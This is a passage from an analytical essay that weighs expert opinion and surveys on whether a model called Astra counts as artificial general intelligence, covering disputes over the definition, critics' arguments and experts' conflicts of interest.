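The best-known survey on this question predates most of the systems in the scorecards' recent results. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published it in 2025, with 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) described a similar divide that spring, with company leaders predicting human-level AI and many researchers dismissing the predictions as marketing.

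The question was about a method, so the 76% figure doesn't measure opinion of any particular system. Besides making models larger, developers have since expanded reinforcement learning and given models tools and better ways to keep notes, so a respondent could believe scaling alone would fail and still think Astra qualifies. Respondents also chose to take part, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

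A more basic problem is that respondents may mean different things by AGI. Mitchell (2024) wrote in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that AI researchers were hotly debating whether the term meant anything coherent. Suppose 100 experts agree that a model can infer goals but does not set its own. If 60 of them think general intelligence requires setting goals and the other 40 think inferring them is enough, 60% will say the model is not AGI and 40% will say it is, even though they all agree about what it can do. Asking about each capacity separately would show this agreement.

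Huxiu argues that the disagreement is itself evidence that no machine has reached AGI, because the dispute would be over if one had. This doesn't follow, because the 100 experts in the example disagree only about the definition, and better evidence about the model would not change their minds.

### Experts on both sides

Several of the people who now disagree about the term "artificial general intelligence" were part of its early history. According to Huxiu, the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, but few people noticed. A few years later, Legg independently suggested it to researchers who needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities. Ben Goertzel co-edited that book.

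Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks that generally intelligent machines have existed for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, which he wrote with Norvig in 2023, argued that the language models of the day had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, despite their many flaws. According to Musser, he reasons that a model has to learn a great deal about the world, as well as grammar, to predict the next word well, and that it can then do things nobody directly trained it to do. He accepts that people differ from these models, because brain damage can destroy someone's language but leave their ability to play chess or compose music.

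This is a strong argument that language models are broad. It doesn't address whether they can work without a request, because Agüera y Arcas measures generality by the range of things people can ask a model to do.

Goertzel, who works at the SingularityNET Foundation, has used Astra and told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is more favourable than it sounds, because a machine that could match an experienced researcher at everything he tried would be well above the level of a typical adult. One person's use of a model is limited evidence about whether it can produce original ideas. OpenAI's and Anthropic's mathematical results in the autumn are better evidence, though some came from other models and with human guidance.

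Joscha Bach's objection is about how efficiently systems acquire skills. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. Humans would not meet that standard either. His comparison is still a useful criticism of how models learn, since a child becomes fluent in a language after hearing a tiny fraction of the number of words in a model's training data.

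Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. This prediction is testable, but one failure would be weak evidence that Astra lacks general intelligence, since some highly intelligent adults cannot recognise a friend's face, which an eight-year-old can do. More importantly, Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures how a system adapts to new problems, which is only part of intelligence, and he doubts that any single test could cover all of it. Johnson goes further and says that without a stable definition, nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI.

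Marcus makes a related objection to the article by Chen and colleagues. His *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that people who say AGI has arrived are confusing benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depended on heavy optimisation of its prompts. Prompt optimisation can't fully explain Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, because the model scored 62.7% with the same minimal prompt and harness that ARC Prize gives every model.

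Expert judgement is most useful for identifying what the tests have missed. A scorecard covers only the abilities its designers included, but someone who works with a model every day may notice that it never questions a badly framed request. Experts can also judge whether a result supports its publisher's interpretation, as the AGI Society did with the Navier–Stokes proof.

The experts' overall verdicts deserve less weight, partly because many of the experts have something to gain. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Agüera y Arcas works for a company that sells language models, Goertzel's foundation develops its own AI, and Marcus has a bet and a reputation as a sceptic to defend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but Walsh replied that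 OpenAI needs to achieve it to keep raising money.

Judgements that go against the speaker's interests are more persuasive. ARC Prize declined to announce that its test had detected the first AGI, though doing so would have brought it enormous attention. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and saying that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. His warning about the power of his own company's models is harder to dismiss as salesmanship than a supplier's congratulations, although he was not judging whether those models were AGI.
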